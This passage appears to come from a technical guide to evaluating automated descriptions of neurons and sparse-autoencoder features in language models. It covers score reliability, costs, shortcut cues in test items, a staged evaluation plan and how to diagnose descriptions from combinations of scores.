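In a trial with five neurons, 300 images and nine raters per image, the rater error rate η was about 0.13. If a concept is rare (β = 0.01) and two of three raters answer yes, a majority vote counts it as present, but the probability P that it is present is only 0.06. Even with three yes answers, P is 0.75. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for an image that would confuse anyone. The trial also used clear concepts such as "lizard", so raters may make more mistakes on vaguer descriptions.

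Published figures for the combined saving range from about 60-fold to about 150-fold. With a 150-fold saving, a study of 180 descriptions costs $720 instead of $108,000, or $4 per description. With a 60-fold saving, each description costs about $10.

The full study compared methods for describing neurons in two vision models, and the weighted lists of concepts from earlier work by Oikarinen and Weng, who also worked on this study, did best overall. One version of those lists was produced partly with SigLIP, which this study also uses to guide the choice of images and can use to supply the prior β. This overlap may favor the lists, and repeating the comparison with a different model in place of SigLIP would show how large any advantage is.

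### Repeat runs

A score is hard to use if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study from ETH Zürich, measured how consistent four scores are when researchers change the corpus, the sample of activating passages, the explainer or the wording of the description. It used about 250 features from each of Pythia-160M and the multilingual Swiss model Apertus-8B.

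The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

The between-feature variance measures how much features really differ in score, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If the first is 0.02 and the second is 0.06, the ICC is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation reflects stable differences between features. The study treats values below 0.50 as poor and values from 0.75 as good. Averaging independent runs divides the within-feature variance by the number of runs, so nine runs would raise the ICC in this example to 0.75.

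In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4 versions) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw (5) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

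Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on a description's wording, but they depend heavily on the passages. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code and in an encyclopedia, but that doesn't explain why scores vary between draws from the same corpus. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws led to the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01 because the passages differed.

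The ICCs for simulation, which the study describes as showing rankings less consistent than chance, seem to be negative because average scores differ between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranges from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, although with more than 200 features the averages of random draws should agree to within a few hundredths. The five draws have the same order by average score on Apertus, which suggests that something common to all features, such as a shared random seed, shifts the scores in each draw. The version of the ICC used for draws counts these shifts as within-feature variance. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, removing them would raise the ICC to roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor but no longer worse than chance.

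The study also compares the ten highest-scoring features from different runs, for researchers who want to pick out the best-described features. It divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divides the result by its value for random lists. A value of 1 means the lists overlap as much as random lists would. With 250 features, a value of 6 means two lists of ten share about two features, and 43 means they share about nine.

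| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Explainer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 3.8 |
| Wording | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 42.9 / 30.2 |

A top-ten list from one draw is therefore almost useless for predicting the list from another. Fuzzing does best, with about two features appearing in both lists. Detection's figures may depend partly on how the researchers broke ties, because its scores in the paper's examples move in steps of 0.05 and many features could share tenth place.

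The four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than SAE design did, on every score and for both models. The exact shares are less certain. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59 per cent of the variance according to the text, but 50 per cent according to the detailed table. SAE design accounts for only 2 per cent in the table, so the conclusion holds with either figure. A small difference between two SAE designs, measured with one draw from one corpus, is weak evidence that one is easier to describe.

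### Is fuzzing unreliable?

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* calls fuzzing unreliable under every condition and advises against using it alone. Yet fuzzing had the highest correlation with Paulo and colleagues' human ratings. A score is reliable if repeating the test gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it should. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, the broad "stop" description gets a perfect simulation score in nearly every small test.

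An unreliable score can correlate with other measures only to a limited extent, because random error weakens the correlation. The correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so with an ICC of 0.25 the limit is 0.50. A correlation of 0.69 with human ratings requires a reliability of at least 0.48, but fuzzing's ICCs in the ETH Zürich study range from 0.02 to 0.35. The two results therefore probably don't describe the same test on similar features.

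The tests seem to differ. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in the ETH Zürich study, where guessing would give 0.50, while Paulo and colleagues' median was 0.76. Fuzzing scores in the ETH Zürich examples also differ in steps of 0.05, as they would with ten correctly and ten wrongly marked passages. Guessing on 20 such passages would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The observed standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.12, so scores varied between features about as little as they would from guessing, and no score can rank features consistently under those conditions.

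The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently. One passage describes fuzzing as hiding some tokens and asking whether the original token would activate the feature. The printed prompt instead marks tokens and has the judge check whether the marks are right, as Paulo and colleagues' prompt does. The detection prompt tells the judge to return 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", although detection marks no tokens. The released code might show which version the researchers ran.

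The simulation prompt asks for one number per text, which also affects how to interpret that score's results. A correlation over 20 texts has a standard error of about 0.2, so it will vary a lot between draws. OpenAI's method compares predictions on hundreds of tokens, so its repeat scores could be more stable, though tokens from the same passage are not independent evidence.

The study gives good reason to distrust its own fuzzing scores, but it is weak evidence against fuzzing as Paulo and colleagues run it. Heap and colleagues found fuzzing scores near chance for the noise control and higher for the other models, which would not happen if the method produced only random scores. A better test would repeat Paulo and colleagues' procedure on the same features with several draws and calculate the ICC from those scores.

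### Reporting a score

The ETH Zürich researchers recommend checking that scores are stable before using them to compare SAEs. By default, the check repeats the evaluation with several random draws, keeping everything else fixed. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Checking whether the descriptions stay similar can't replace this test, as the algebra example shows. The researchers' own five-draw experiment on Pythia took 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours.

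Their checklist asks authors to report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating passages and how the authors chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the scorer, which the study held fixed, because Choi and colleagues' descriptions scored much lower with a different simulator. Authors should also report how they chose the silent passages, because random ones seldom show that a description such as "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Repeated random draws would give that description nearly the same high score each time, so it could easily pass a stability check.

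## Choosing scores, budgeting and reading disagreements

A large SAE has 100,000 features or more, so most projects can't run every test on every feature. They have to decide which scores to compute for which features, and what to conclude when the scores disagree.

### What each score costs

Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to score one feature on 100 passages and worked out the price for 100,000 features.

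| Score | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | none | about $50 (with an embedding model) | – |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

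The Llama column matches a price of about $0.34 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. With other prices, in dollars per million tokens, the cost for 100,000 features is

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 10

GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output in late 2025, according to *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025). At those prices, detection costs (17,000 × 0.15 + 240 × 0.60) / 10 = $269, less than half the Llama figure.

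In July 2024, EleutherAI listed a price of $125 per million features for detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini. That is about 20 times cheaper per feature than the estimate above because it covers only five passages per feature. At the same rate, 100 passages for each of 100,000 features would cost $250, close to the $269 above.

The Claude price for all-at-once simulation is hypothetical, because the leading closed models don't return the log-probabilities that this mode needs. A researcher using Claude would have to pay the token-by-token price. On Llama, simulation costs about 6 times as much as detection all at once and about 32 times as much token by token. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing detection on Llama with simulation on Claude, because Claude is the better simulator. That comparison makes simulation look hundreds of times more expensive, though Claude raised the median simulation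 score only from 0.29 to 0.33.

### Conflicting claims about cost

The amount of compute simulation needs depends on the simulator, so Puri and colleagues can be right to call it "computationally expensive" in one passage and "computationally efficient" in another. Of the 104,900 input tokens in the all-at-once mode, 87,500 can be cached, presumably because they are instructions and worked examples that recur in every prompt. A simulator trained for the task, like the one Choi and colleagues built, doesn't need them. It is also a much smaller model, and it processes only the remaining 17,400 or so tokens, roughly as many as detection uses.

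Reported savings can also combine the effects of a new method and a cheaper model. EleutherAI put the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods, which is roughly 150 times as much. The same pipeline would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so using Llama instead of Claude accounts for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of about 24 may also include a change of model, since EleutherAI doesn't say which model the $200,000 figure assumes.

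### Synthetic tests, steering and activations

For FADE, Puri and colleagues estimate that generating the synthetic texts costs $0.0012 per feature and rating 500 natural passages costs $0.003, or $120 and $300 for 100,000 features. Computing time adds about $2,400, which they attribute partly to a poor configuration, and recording activations on the control corpus costs $24 per subject model. They base these estimates on token counts and an assumed GPU price of $1 an hour.

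They give no separate figure for steering, but their settings allow a rough estimate. With seven settings, 50 texts and 30 new tokens per text, the subject model generates 10,500 tokens per feature, and the judge rates 350 continuations. At the rate for natural passages, the ratings cost about $0.002. Assuming the subject model continues all 50 texts at once and takes 50 milliseconds per token, generation takes about 10 seconds and costs $0.003. Steering would then cost about $0.005 per feature, or $500 for 100,000 features, and more for a large subject model. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring needs only 480 generated tokens per feature, although searching for the right strength adds more runs.

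Collecting activations can cost more than any of these tests. Puri and colleagues used 524 GPU hours to find the top-activating passages for an SAE with about 16,000 features, which works out to $32 per 1,000 features. Detection costs about $6 per 1,000. But they searched 2.3 billion tokens, about 230 times as many as Paulo and colleagues. Evaluators can also reuse the stored activations for every score.

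### Checks that need no language model

Some useful checks need very little compute. EleutherAI looks for features with 20 or fewer distinct tokens among the top 80 per cent of their activations. It then puts each of those tokens into a sentence with 19 random tokens and measures how often the feature still fires. If it nearly always does, a description that names only the tokens is probably adequate. The "stop" feature would almost never fire on these sentences, because "don't" or "won't" would rarely come before "stop", and this would show that the description "the word 'stop'" leaves out a condition.

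It also helps to check whether the test items give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. The passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of the activating ones the feature fires most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

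Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. The rule would still score 0.880 if the marks on the silent passages were placed randomly. Tests built with the current version of EleutherAI's software have a different flaw, because every silent passage has a mark at the same position. A rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. The software had also given the explainer 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each feature.

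Simulation tests have a similar weakness, because a simulator can score well just by telling top-activating passages from random ones. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, predicting constant firing throughout the five top-activating passages and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. The comparison favors the simple rule, since GPT-4 wasn't told which passages were the top ones.

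Chen found little sign that the judges relied on the middle-token cue, although only 16 items per judge could have revealed it. The results therefore don't show that published fuzzing scores rank features wrongly, but they do show that a score of 0.84 is not by itself evidence that the judge used the description. Researchers can check whether the judge used it by scoring the same items with descriptions borrowed from other features. In one such test, on natural passages cut at random positions, an 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

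### A staged procedure

EleutherAI recommends using cheap methods to survey the features and expensive ones for detail. The plan below applies this advice to an SAE with 100,000 features, using the Llama prices above.

1. **Screen every feature.** Embedding scores cost about $50. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the middle half of real descriptions scored between 0.57 and 0.80, and the middle half of random ones between 0.44 and 0.57. A cut-off of 0.57 would therefore keep three-quarters of the real descriptions and reject three-quarters of the random ones. This is good enough to decide which descriptions to rewrite, but not which to discard. Descriptions of conjunctions and other function words need a different test, because embedding scores handle them badly.

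2. **Run detection and fuzzing on a random sample of 1,000 features.** The sample should include features that failed the screen, so that it also reveals the screen's mistakes. For detection, use 100 firing passages from every level of activation, 50 random negatives and 50 hard ones. With 200 passages per feature for each score, the two scores cost about $25 together. Turning a 10-million-token corpus into vectors, to search for hard negatives, adds about $1.30. Record the accuracy on each kind of passage separately. In EleutherAI's early experiments, fuzzing judges did well on correctly marked passages but failed on wrongly marked ones, which an average can hide.

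3. **Run synthetic tests where a condition may be missing.** Good candidates are descriptions that name a single word or a narrow topic and did well on random negatives. Ask the generator for near misses as well as matching texts. Testing all 1,000 features would cost about $25 at Puri and colleagues' rates.

4. **Steer with the features that will guide an intervention.** At about half a cent per feature, the computing costs less than the time someone spends reading the output.

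5. **Repeat the draws before ranking anything.** The ten best features in one draw may have almost nothing in common with the ten best in another, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found. Five draws raise the cost of detection and fuzzing on the sample to about $126.

The plan costs about $200, excluding steering and collecting activations. Running detection and fuzzing once on all 100,000 features, with 200 passages for each score, would cost about $2,500 and would not show how stable the scores are.

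### Adjusting the plan to the purpose

**Labelling a large dictionary.** People who search a catalogue of features need to know how often its descriptions are wrong, and the sample of 1,000 gives that error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The catalogue should show the screening score beside each description and mark it as a rough guide. A user who wants to rely on a particular feature can run detection with hard negatives on it for about a cent.

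**Comparing SAEs.** Repeat draws and a random baseline matter most, and the corpus, explainer and scorer should be the same for every SAE. Detection scores vary between features with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so with 250 features per SAE, a gap of less than 0.03 between the averages could be due to chance, even before counting the variation between draws. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* recommends sampling separately from features that contribute a lot to the SAE's total activation and features that contribute little, because those that contribute most tend to have slightly worse descriptions.

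The choice of score can change whether a larger SAE appears better than a smaller one. Paulo and colleagues found that the larger SAE on Gemma 2 9B had a higher median detection score (0.74 against 0.70), but Puri and colleagues found that the larger SAE on Gemma 2 2B had lower average clarity. The subject models differ, but so do the tests, since detection with random negatives seldom penalises a description for leaving out a condition.

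Rare features add another bias. About 30 per cent of the features in Paulo and colleagues' larger SAE fired no more than 200 times in the corpus, compared with about 10 per cent in the smaller one. A test that requires many passages where a feature fires therefore excludes proportionally more features from the larger SAE.

**Choosing a feature to steer.** Output tests should come before input tests here. A researcher can search the lists of tokens that features promote, pick a few dozen candidates and steer with each at several strengths, using prompts like those in the intended application. Anyone using FADE should turn off the rule that skips steering when clarity or responsiveness is low. Input tests become useful if the intervention will apply only when the feature fires.

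**Supporting a safety claim.** A safety claim usually concerns only a few features, so each can get a much stricter test. For a feature that fires on one passage in 10,000, showing a precision of at least 0.5 requires 30,000 random negatives, which cost only about $1.80 to run through detection. The main burden is human time, because a judge that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the negatives would leave someone 300 false alarms to read.

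Recall matters more than precision when a researcher concludes that a behaviour is absent because a feature did not fire. But even perfect recall would show only that the description covers every passage on which the feature fires. The feature might still miss cases of the behaviour that other features respond to, so the researcher has to check that it fires on known examples of the behaviour. A claim that the model uses the feature also needs evidence from interventions.

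### Reading combinations of scores

The feature numbers in the next table are from Puri and colleagues' examples.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, fair or good responsiveness and purity | Too broad: the right word or topic, but a missing condition | 128 ("belt"), 475 ("self"), 653 ("make") | Compare the generated texts that failed with passages on which the feature fires |
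| Low responsiveness and purity | Too broad: much of the sampled text fits the description | 10647 | Narrow the description and test it on hard negatives |
| Good clarity, low purity | Polysemantic, or too narrow a description | 7657, 5183 (names such as "Bryson") | Read the strongly activating passages that the judge rejected |
| Reduced clarity and purity | The feature fires on the described word and many unrelated ones | 1776 ("each") | Look for a theme in the other words, and if there is none, report that the feature has no simple description |
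| Good input scores, weak steering score | Describes the inputs but not the effects | 1139 ("into trouble") | Write a second description from the output |
| Low responsiveness, few or no relevant passages | The corpus lacks the concept | 3286 (line breaks) | Try another corpus |

The descriptions of features 128 and 10647 are both too broad, but only the second has low purity, probably because the text it describes is more common. Few passages in a sample mention belts, so few can match the description "belt" without activating the feature. A description that fits a large share of ordinary text can match many passages that don't activate the feature, which lowers its purity.

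The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has a clarity of 1.00 and a purity of 0.60, a pattern that a polysemantic feature also produces. If the passages the judge rejected contain "won't stop", the description is too narrow, but if they contain computer code, the feature has a second meaning.

Feature 1139 promotes words related to trouble. The description generated from its activating passages, which mentions "into" and "trouble" in situations that lead to a problem, did better on clarity. The single word "trouble" and a list of the words the feature promotes both did better on faithfulness. A reader would prefer the longer description for browsing text and one of the shorter ones for steering.

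Feature 3286 shows how a corpus can mislead an explainer. Puri and colleagues split their corpus into sentences, which removed the line breaks that this feature appears to respond to. Their explainer, given only unrelated sentences, described the feature as responding to mathematical expressions. Rewording that description would not help, because the explainer's input contained no line breaks.

Before accepting any of these diagnoses, a researcher should check that the scorer applied the description correctly. A stronger judge or a person needs to review only the passages on which the scores disagree, so this check takes little work.

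### The "stop" feature under every score

The last table lists the scores for the "stop" feature, assuming a scorer that makes no mistakes. All the numbers are invented or follow from the invented corpus.

| Test | "Stop" (broad) | "Stop" after "don't" (narrow) | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" (exact) | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five top and five random passages | usually 1.00 | usually 0.77 | 1.00 | Narrow |
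| Simulation, whole corpus | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Both |
| Detection, 20 random negatives | 0.996 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Narrow |
| Detection, 10 random and 10 hard negatives | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Both |
| Fuzzing, wrong marks on unrelated words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Narrow |
| Responsiveness, 480 random silent passages | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Both, but the narrow one barely |
| Purity, 480 random silent passages | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Both |
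| Clarity | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Broad |
| Input-based test, chance of passing | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Broad, about 6 times in 10 |

Steering is missing because none of the three descriptions mentions an effect.

Detection with random negatives and clarity complement each other, since detection exposes the narrow description and clarity exposes the broad one. Detection with mixed negatives exposes both, with scores of 0.75 and 0.80, but the researcher still needs the separate figures for each kind of passage to tell which error each description makes.
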